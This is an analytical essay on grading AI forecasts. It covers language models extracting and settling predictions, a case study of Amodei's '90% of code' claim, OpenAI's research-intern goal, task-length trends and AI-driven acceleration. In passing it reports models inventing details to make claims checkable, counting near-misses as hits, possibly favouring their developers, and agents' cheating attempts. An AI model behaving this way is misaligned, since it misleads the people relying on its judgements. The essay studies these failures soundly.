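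In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, the grader reports finding 33 predictions by hand. A language model listed 29, of which the grader accepted 23, including two the grader had overlooked. If the other 21 each match one of the 33, the model found a little under two thirds of them. It merged separate claims about an AI system's size, training time and cost into one prediction, which is false if any part is false. It also missed several negative predictions, such as that AIs would not cleverly deceive people, although the second prompt asks for them.

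o3-mini was worse at settling predictions. Without web search, it scored those for 2022 and 2023 from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), and its scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average. A rule that gave every prediction for those two years a 2 would have differed by only about 0.47. The model even gave a verdict on a prediction for 2030, which a simple check of the date would have prevented. The grader hoped that web search and a better procedure would cut the gap to about 0.2.

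### A larger test

Bosse and colleagues gave their models web search and filtered questions much more strictly. They wanted new questions for testing AI forecasters, so they started from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts instead of other people's predictions. Models turned these into 14,073 draft questions. Other models then rated each draft for quality and ambiguity on a four-point scale, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating on both. Each draft also had to be a question that a model could "very certainly" settle, meaning with a success probability above 95%. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

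Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters review 149 of their automatically generated questions. The forecasters accepted 75%, rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert later settled a random 100 questions by hand and found three that nobody could settle properly. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions are flawed, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. That figure is just inside the interval, so the evidence that the automated questions are better is weak. The automated questions were also unusually easy to settle, because all of them came due within three months and the filters had removed any that needed a hard-to-find source.

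To settle the questions, the researchers ran three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with different instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled any disagreement among the three. The final verdicts differed from the expert's on four of the 100 questions, including two that should have been left unanswered and two that were answered incorrectly. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Always answering "no" would have been wrong on about 30% of the questions, so the agents' research clearly helped.

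Even with help from AI, the expert needed 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for all 1,499. The three agents gave different answers on only 131 questions, which a person could settle in about 28 hours. But checking only those questions would miss mistakes that all the agents make. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. The agents also had trouble with search forms, data that loads only after a click, and long PDF documents.

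Graders of AI predictions can't assume the same 5% error rate, because none of the study's 12 topic groups was about AI. Many AI predictions also turn out false only if some obscure event never happened, and questions of that kind misled the agents.

The finding that 96% of questions had no flaw doesn't show whether the model extracts predictions faithfully, either. When a draft needed work, the researchers told the model to put quality ahead of faithfulness and to be willing to change a number if that made the outcome more uncertain. This makes a better tournament question, but a grader who changed someone's prediction this way would be grading a claim that person never made.

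### Filtering out what nobody could decide

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether models could predict scientific results, and found that the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. To build the test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn the abstracts of published papers into statements about the future, such as that a method would reach a certain score by a certain month. They then had xAI's Grok-3 check each statement twice, once for faithfulness to the abstract and once for whether "a third party could decide yes/no without guessing".

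A statement passes the second check if it names a measurable result, such as 72.4% accuracy on a particular test. It fails if it says only that a method "improves performance", or that it is "comparable" to another system when the source doesn't explain how to compare their performance.

| Source of the statements | Written | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists of popular AI papers | 1,060 | 496 | 47% |
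| Nature | 2,113 | 1,299 | 61% |
| Science | 1,039 | 671 | 65% |
| Cell | 495 | 230 | 46% |
| AI benchmark leaderboards | 59 | 59 | 100% |
| All | 4,766 | 2,755 | 58% |

The published counts don't separate unfaithful statements from undecidable ones, but over half the statements from AI papers failed, even though an earlier filter had removed abstracts without a concrete result. Statements from interviews and speeches would probably fail far more often. The leaderboard statements all passed, presumably because each one includes a benchmark and a score.

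On a sample of 200 papers, human reviewers agreed with about 94% of Grok-3's decisions to keep a yes-or-no statement. That figure doesn't show how many good statements the filter rejected. To assess a forecaster fairly, a grader should publish the rejected statements too, because the forecaster may look more precise than they were if all their vague predictions are removed.

### Four ways to distort a prediction

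A language model that has to write a checkable statement may invent details to make it checkable. o3-mini attached the year 2030 to a passage about China's plans for Taiwan that Kokotajlo had placed in 2024. GPT-4o read an abstract that reported cheaper reasoning with a slight loss of performance, and wrote that a method would cut costs by 30% with a loss of less than 2%. Grok-3 rejected the invented numbers, but a human reviewer kept them. Neither study counted how often models invent details. A filter that checks only whether a statement is decidable makes the problem worse, because "30%" is easier to check than "cheaper".

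Models can also lose context. Kokotajlo offered his scenario as one way things might go, but that qualification disappears when a model turns the scenario into a list of declarative sentences. There are no figures for how often this happens, but Wu and colleagues have some evidence on a related problem, which is that models can overlook a condition when they look for the answer. They gave four models unrestricted web search and asked them to judge statements about 500 papers that were already public. Some statements matched the paper, and others had one detail changed. The models were right only 58% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

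GPT-5.4, for example, had to say whether a paper would show a certain effect for particles smaller than 2 nanometers. It found the right paper and answered yes, but the paper gave no such size limit. When asked whether any system would score 90% on a programming test by June 2025, it found scores of about 85% and answered yes because further progress seemed likely. The wording may have encouraged this, since the questions asked what *would* happen. Some of the altered statements may also have been true because of a different paper, which would make the models look worse than they were. Even so, a grader should worry that a model will count something close to the predicted event as the event itself.

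When a language model restates an old prediction, knowledge of the outcome can leak into the new wording. A model trained on text about ChatGPT may restate a vague 2021 remark about "AI assistants" so that it fits ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent a similar leak by forbidding any name or term that a paper had introduced, since it would reveal which discovery had happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that leaked information is an acknowledged problem in many studies that test AI forecasters on already resolved questions. For extraction, the danger is plausible but unmeasured. One could test for it by having two models, one trained before the outcomes and one after, restate the same old texts, and checking whether the second model's versions come true more often.

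A model may also favor its developer. In August 2026 the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence scored her predictions for the year with a lot of help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. One prediction was about whether AI could play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, and part of the evidence was that Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* set up betting markets on the report's forecasts. If the forecasters don't grade themselves, the plan is to give the exact wording to an Anthropic model, which would then have to judge any forecast that concerns Anthropic.

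None of these sources shows that such a bias exists. A grader could look for it by swapping the company names in the evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to use models from companies with no stake in the claim.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Kokotajlo's section on 2023 contains the sentence "Self driving cars and drone delivery don't seem to be happening anytime soon." It is a negative prediction phrased as a description, so a model might skip it on a first reading. If the model does pick it up, it should split the sentence in two, since cars and drones could turn out differently. The half about cars can then become any of these statements:

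| Restatement | What the restater decided | Effect of one driverless taxi service in one city |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023, no company will sell driverless rides to the public | "Happening" means existing at all | Proves it false |
| In 2023, driverless cars will make fewer than 1% of car trips in the United States | "Happening" means wide use, and 1% is the limit | Almost none |
| In a 2023 survey, most experts will say that wide use is over five years away | "Seem" refers to opinion, and "soon" means five years | None directly |

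A third party could settle the first two statements, and also the third if whoever restates the prediction names a survey that is certain to take place. Filtering for verifiability therefore doesn't show which of them to use. A faithfulness check would flag the 1% and the five years because they aren't in the text, but without numbers like these the second and third statements are too vague to settle. The date is also uncertain, because "anytime soon", said from the standpoint of 2023, refers to the years after 2023, but a model following the prompt might well give 2023 as the date.

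A human grader, ideally one who doesn't know the outcome, has to decide what "happening" means, whether the forecast is about cars or about opinion, and how long "soon" lasts. The pipeline can reduce the number of these decisions by first settling every reasonable version of the prediction. If all the versions get the same verdict, it doesn't matter which one Kokotajlo meant. If the verdicts differ, the grader can choose one version and give reasons, or record the prediction as too ambiguous to score.

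### Public ledgers

Some people publish running lists of AI predictions with verdicts. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes forecasters' original words, sometimes with their own verdicts. In 2023, for example, Jessica Taylor wrote that models might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked this false and said she had underestimated progress. Because the list keeps her exact wording, readers can see that she wrote "probably" and judge the prediction themselves.

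AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a more formal but very small example. Its August 15, 2026 issue lists 12 forecasts, five of which have verdicts. The one hit is the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses are forecasts by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists, Elon Musk about AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce, and Dario Amodei about AI-written code. Entries include a grading rule, quotations with links to archived copies, and a dated history of changes. Two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts "blind". Grok comes from Musk's company, so it would be a poor choice for checking his forecast.

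The entry on Hinton shows why the quotations matter. In 2016 he said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training them. The ledger's test is instead whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and the verdict is "missed" because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The rise shows that his advice would have been bad. But hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, so the headcount doesn't settle his prediction about performance. The entry was added in June 2026, long after the outcome was known.

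The site reports that 20% of its five settled forecasts came true. Even if the five were independent and a random sample of AI predictions, that result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. A single mistaken verdict would change the 20% to 0% or 40%. The sample isn't random, since the ledger's only stated rule is to log the "loudest public predictions", and loud predictions are probably bolder than most. The forecasts also come from five different people, so the rate doesn't describe any one forecaster's record. A ledger would be more useful if its keepers followed a written rule for which claims to include, such as every dated statement about AI in a company head's public speeches, and added each claim before anyone knew how it turned out.

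## The methods applied to four recent claims

A one-word verdict such as "missed" hides several decisions: which sentence the grader used, what its words meant, and what counted as evidence. Four recent claims, three from Anthropic or its chief executive and one from OpenAI, show how much can depend on them. The methods described so far combine into one procedure:

1. Find the original source and copy the whole sentence, with its date and the question the speaker was answering.
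2. Decide what type of claim it is.
3. List every reading that a careful person could hold.
4. Write resolution criteria for each reading.
5. Look for hidden assumptions.
6. Find a baseline, either from a simple rule or from an informed outsider.
7. Give each reading its own verdict, or the date on which someone can settle it.

It is hard for a grader to ignore the evidence on claims this well known during steps 3 and 4, so the grader should publish all the readings, not just the one they favor.

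### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how AI would affect jobs. Amodei answered that programming was not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He said that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months, but that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

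So he did not predict that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) broadened his forecast to 90% of "all the code produced". In a photo caption, the magazine also omitted his "may", reporting that he said AI would write all code by the same time next year.

This is a timeline, and its last possible date was September 10, 2025. Amodei gave no probability for it. Earlier in the conversation he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, but that was about AI matching Nobel Prize winners within about two to four years. If a grader applied that figure to the forecast about code and the forecast failed, the Brier penalty would be 0.49 to 0.64. It would be safer to ask readers what probability they take "I think" to mean. The twelve-month forecast can't be scored under Kent's rule, because "may" gives no odds.

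Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalizing from Anthropic's experience, but a listener could reasonably have taken him to mean programmers everywhere. His verb, "writing", is clearer because it requires AI to be producing the code, not just to be capable of it.

| Whose code | What a grader would measure on September 10, 2025 | Verdict |
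|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | AI's share of new lines in a random sample of the world's software projects | Almost certainly false |
| Anthropic's production code | AI's share of the lines merged into the company's codebase | Probably false |
| All of Anthropic's code | The same share, including scripts and experiments | Can't be settled from published figures |

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic itself published in June 2026, provides the best evidence. It puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic published no figure for September 2025. If the share was still below 90% in May 2026, the forecast took over fourteen months to come true instead of at most six. Anthropic's engineers are also among the heaviest users of AI, so the rest of the world is very unlikely to have reached 90% by September 2025.

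The defense of the forecast relies on the third reading. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that its leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. The footnote doesn't date the estimates, so a grader can't tell whether the company reached 90% on time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claims only that models write "most of the code at major AI companies", which has a lower threshold and a narrower scope. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but he was talking about the overall trend, and that margin is too wide to grade a forecast with a six-month deadline.

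Critics argue that people heard a claim about programming in general, with a deadline that has passed. AI Forecast Ledger marks the claim "missed", which is right for the first reading and probably for the second.

All three readings assume that lines of code are a good measure of who does the work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had still typed as much as in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%, even though it had replaced none of their work. If they typed less, as seems likely, the share was higher. The second reading may therefore have come true around the middle of 2026, although Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity.

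A natural baseline is to predict no change. That would have put the share at a few percent, which was off by more than 75 percentage points by May 2026. Amodei's 90% was off by less than ten. He got the date wrong, but someone who ignored him would have been much less prepared. Readers who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether he meant everyone's code or his own company's.

### An automated research intern

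In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

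A company's goal is both a plan and a prediction. The people who set it can work to make it come true and can also influence how others judge it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

At least one part of the definition was public before the deadline. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But it called the intern "autonomous", while in September's definition the intern works under human direction. These are quite different claims, and the evidence is much better for an intern that needs direction than for one that can be left alone for three days.

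| Reading | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It can do some such tasks | A few documented successes on tasks of several days, with people helping | Probably true |
| It usually does them with light direction | A success rate above half on a representative set of such tasks | Not shown |
| It does them alone | The same rate, with no help after the task is assigned | Not shown, and doubtful |

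OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore succeeded without help at fewer than half of all tasks of this length, and at fewer than 40% if their overall success rate was 80%. Tasks lasting several days are probably harder, since agents needed more steering as complexity rose.

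OpenAI's claim could still be true, because human interns ask questions too, and an intervention could be a single sentence of clarification. The figure also covers six months in which agents were improving, so the September system may have needed less help. A grader would need to know how much the interventions contributed. For each one, researchers could record whether they had answered a question, corrected a mistake or taken over.

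The other measurements mostly show how heavily researchers use the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. eWeek points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The workday total also includes time agents spend on failed work.

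The goal was also close to what existing trends implied. Anthropic puts the time horizon of a Claude model from March 2025, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, at about an hour and a half. Over eighteen months, that would grow to about nine hours if it doubled every seven months, or to 34 hours, just over four working days, if it doubled every four. Someone who trusted the faster trend would have expected roughly what OpenAI says it achieved.

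For its next goal, OpenAI promises "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" and help advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). It doesn't say how long the research would take a person or how much supervision is allowed. There is still time to add rules, and the draft below is one possible set.

| Component | Draft rule for March 2028 |
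|---|---|
| System | One OpenAI system, with its tools and computing budget fixed before the test |
| Tasks | Twenty unpublished research questions, chosen by outside researchers, half on deep learning and half on alignment, each needing about 160 hours from a skilled person |
| Human role | People may set the question and stop a run for safety. They may not suggest methods, repair code or choose among the results |
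| Success | On at least ten questions, reviewers who don't know who did the work rate it at least as good as a skilled researcher's |
| Outside check | The system also speeds up the current NanoGPT record by at least 10% |
| Judge and date | Outside evaluators publish every result, and the system finishes its work by March 31, 2028 |
| No access | If OpenAI doesn't allow the test, the verdict is "not demonstrated" |

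The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each one percent of speedup took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, a 10% speedup would take roughly 160 hours, or a working month, though METR calls its estimate very uncertain. When METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on a recent record, the models made only small contributions, so the rule would not be trivial to satisfy.

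A shorter set of rules could use Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), but it would also need to specify a task length. OpenAI's goal sounds much like AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated 26% of its own AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026. If reaching AL4 on some tasks were enough, Anthropic would have met OpenAI's goal a year and a half early.

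Careful readers might still disagree about whether choosing the question is part of a researcher's job. In the draft, people choose the question because OpenAI promises a system that works under supervision. A critic could fairly reply that a system that never chooses a problem is still at the level of an intern.

### Weeks of work in 2027

*When AI builds itself* also forecasts the length of tasks AI will be able to complete. Anthropic writes that the length AI can reliably handle has been doubling about every four months, and that if this continues, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year". It adds, "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks."

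The forecast is about tasks of several weeks, and it is scored only if the trend holds. If the same test measures both the trend and the outcome, the condition and the forecast are nearly the same claim. A time horizon of 12 hours that keeps doubling every four months must, by arithmetic, reach several weeks in 2027, so even someone who thinks progress will stop tomorrow can accept the whole sentence.

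A grader can give the claim content in two ways. One is to measure the outcome differently from the condition, for example by giving AI systems real projects from companies instead of test tasks. The other is to drop the condition and ask whether the trend will continue. In the essay, Anthropic considers a stall and says it doesn't think one is likely. On Kent's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 40%, so a reader might infer that the company gave continued progress at least a 60% chance, though Anthropic didn't give that number itself.

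"The trend" is also less definite than it sounds. Anthropic's examples are models that could handle four minutes of work in March 2024, an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours a year later. That length doubled about 4.5 times in the first year, or once every 2.7 months, and three times in the second, or once every four months. Three selected models can't establish a trend, and the doubling time depends on which pair one uses. Anthropic contrasts its four-month figure with an earlier doubling time of seven months, which makes a good baseline.

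The success rate matters even more. According to a footnote, the figures are for 50% reliability, "though the trendline looks the same at 80%". The slope may be the same, but the horizon is much shorter at 80%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The gap is about 3.4 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length almost 14 months after the 50% horizon did.

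In the next table, the 50% row starts at 12 hours in March 2026, and the 80% row starts at METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview in May 2026. A working week is 40 hours.

| Success rate | End of 2027, doubling every four months | End of 2027, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 460 hours (11 weeks) | About 96 hours (2.4 weeks) |
| 80% | About 99 hours (2.5 weeks) | About 22 hours (under three days) |

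If "weeks" means at least two weeks, or 80 hours, the 50% forecast comes true even on the slower trend, so its condition makes little difference. The 80% forecast comes true only on the faster trend. A company that wants to hand over a two-week project will probably care more about the 80% figure, but the published sentence is about the 50% figure.

The forecast for 2026 has a similar problem. METR had already put the Mythos preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is two eight-hour working days. By that measure, tasks of "days" were already in range when Anthropic wrote that they could be by the end of the year. On the faster trend, the 80% horizon would be only about 12 hours by then.

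Resolution criteria for 2027 could therefore read: "By December 31, 2027, an outside evaluator reports that one named AI system completes at least 80% of a set of 20 or more unpublished tasks, each of which takes a skilled person at least 80 hours. Attempts that involve cheating count as failures." A second question would replace 80% with 50%. Keeping Anthropic's condition would require first checking whether METR's horizon had doubled at least every five months since March 2026.

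Both versions assume that somebody will build such tasks. Just having one person do each task once would take at least 1,600 hours. If nobody builds them, the question should be marked unresolved. Both versions also assume that a task with a clear right answer represents two weeks of a person's work, though much of that time may be spent finding out what others want. Careful readers could disagree about that assumption even after seeing the results.

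### AI building faster AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues for slowing AI development. One of his reasons is that "AI has been advancing drastically faster" since about the summer. He says this acceleration is "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which he calls recursive self-improvement and says is starting to happen across the industry.

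This claim is about the present, so it needs current evidence rather than a deadline. It also combines two claims, that AI is advancing faster and that AI is doing much of the research, and either could be true without the other. AI might be advancing faster for some other reason, such as more computing power. Or AI might be doing much of the research while progress continues at its old pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

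**Speed.** In the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Better evidence came on November 5, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

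That supports a claim of faster progress at one company. It doesn't cover OpenAI or Google, and it doesn't show whether the change came "since roughly this summer", because METR compared the periods before and after October 2025. Whether a doubling is "drastic" depends on the reader, but it was more than some informed outsiders expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

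The estimate depends heavily on models the public hasn't seen. According to thezvi, Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A fair comparison must also date old and new models the same way. Dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training would make a steady trend look as if it had sped up.

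Infobae lists two more of METR's reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look more remarkable by comparison.

METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. That share would satisfy "driven primarily". But researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions were still rare, so "AI building AI" is misleading if readers picture a machine working alone.

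Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, which can be consistent with METR's finding. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. The index figure of 1.9 gives about 1.7, and both results are below two. Applying the same 80% to METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.6, so a twofold effect is still possible, and one new model can push a figure this close to the threshold past it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

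Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for these estimates. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median answer was that the Mythos preview made them about four times as productive. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and partly because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

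Outsiders can't fully check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his explanation that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

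The strength of the claim about cause also depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids the term because people use it inconsistently. It instead distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to the next version, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Two METR researchers wrote the paper with seven other economists to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026).

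| Version of the claim | What it requires | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | AI helps to make the next AI | True, and true for years |
| Main cause | Over half of the recent speedup would disappear without AI's help | Probably true at Anthropic |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing | Untested |

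METR found that growth in computing power had not sped up. This doesn't mean that growth had stopped, so the finding is not evidence for the third version. Nobody has observed what would happen if Anthropic's supply of chips and researchers stayed fixed.

Even complete automation wouldn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before. If each generation also takes three times as much research to build as the last, it takes one and a half times as long to arrive, so progress slows down even though machines do all the work. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. These numbers are invented, but the paper derives conditions of this kind from estimates of how strongly each quantity responds to the others.

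Amodei's sentence requires only the second version to be true. His fear that the process could outrun people's ability to control AI is more convincing if the third version is also true. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which implies that Amodei didn't think it had happened yet.

To test the speed claim further, evaluators could check whether Anthropic's index scores rise at least 1.5 times as fast between July 2026 and June 2027 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The best way to test the cause would be to assign similar research projects at random to teams with and without the newest models and compare their progress. A company racing its competitors may refuse. A weaker alternative is to give a second outside group the unredacted data and have it estimate AI's share without knowing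 METR's estimate.

### The four claims side by side

| Claim | Verdict or date | Where two careful readers could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months (March 2025) | Almost certainly false for all code and probably false for Anthropic's production code. Can't be settled for all of Anthropic's code | Whose code Amodei meant, and whether scripts count |
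| OpenAI has an automated research intern (September 2026) | Probably true if people may help. Not shown for reliable or unaided work | How much help an intern may need |
| OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | March 31, 2028 | Whether a researcher must choose the questions |
| If the trend holds, AI could do weeks of work in 2027 (June 2026) | December 31, 2027, with separate verdicts at 50% and 80% success | Which success rate matters, and whether test tasks stand for real work |
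| AI is advancing drastically faster (September 2026) | Supported at Anthropic, at about twice the earlier pace. Open for the industry and for a change since the summer | Whether twice as fast is "drastic", and whether the earlier pace was normal |
| AI itself is the main cause (September 2026) | Probably true at Anthropic, on evidence that outsiders can't fully check. Self-sustaining acceleration is untested | How far to trust METR's 80%, and whether assistants count as AI building AI |
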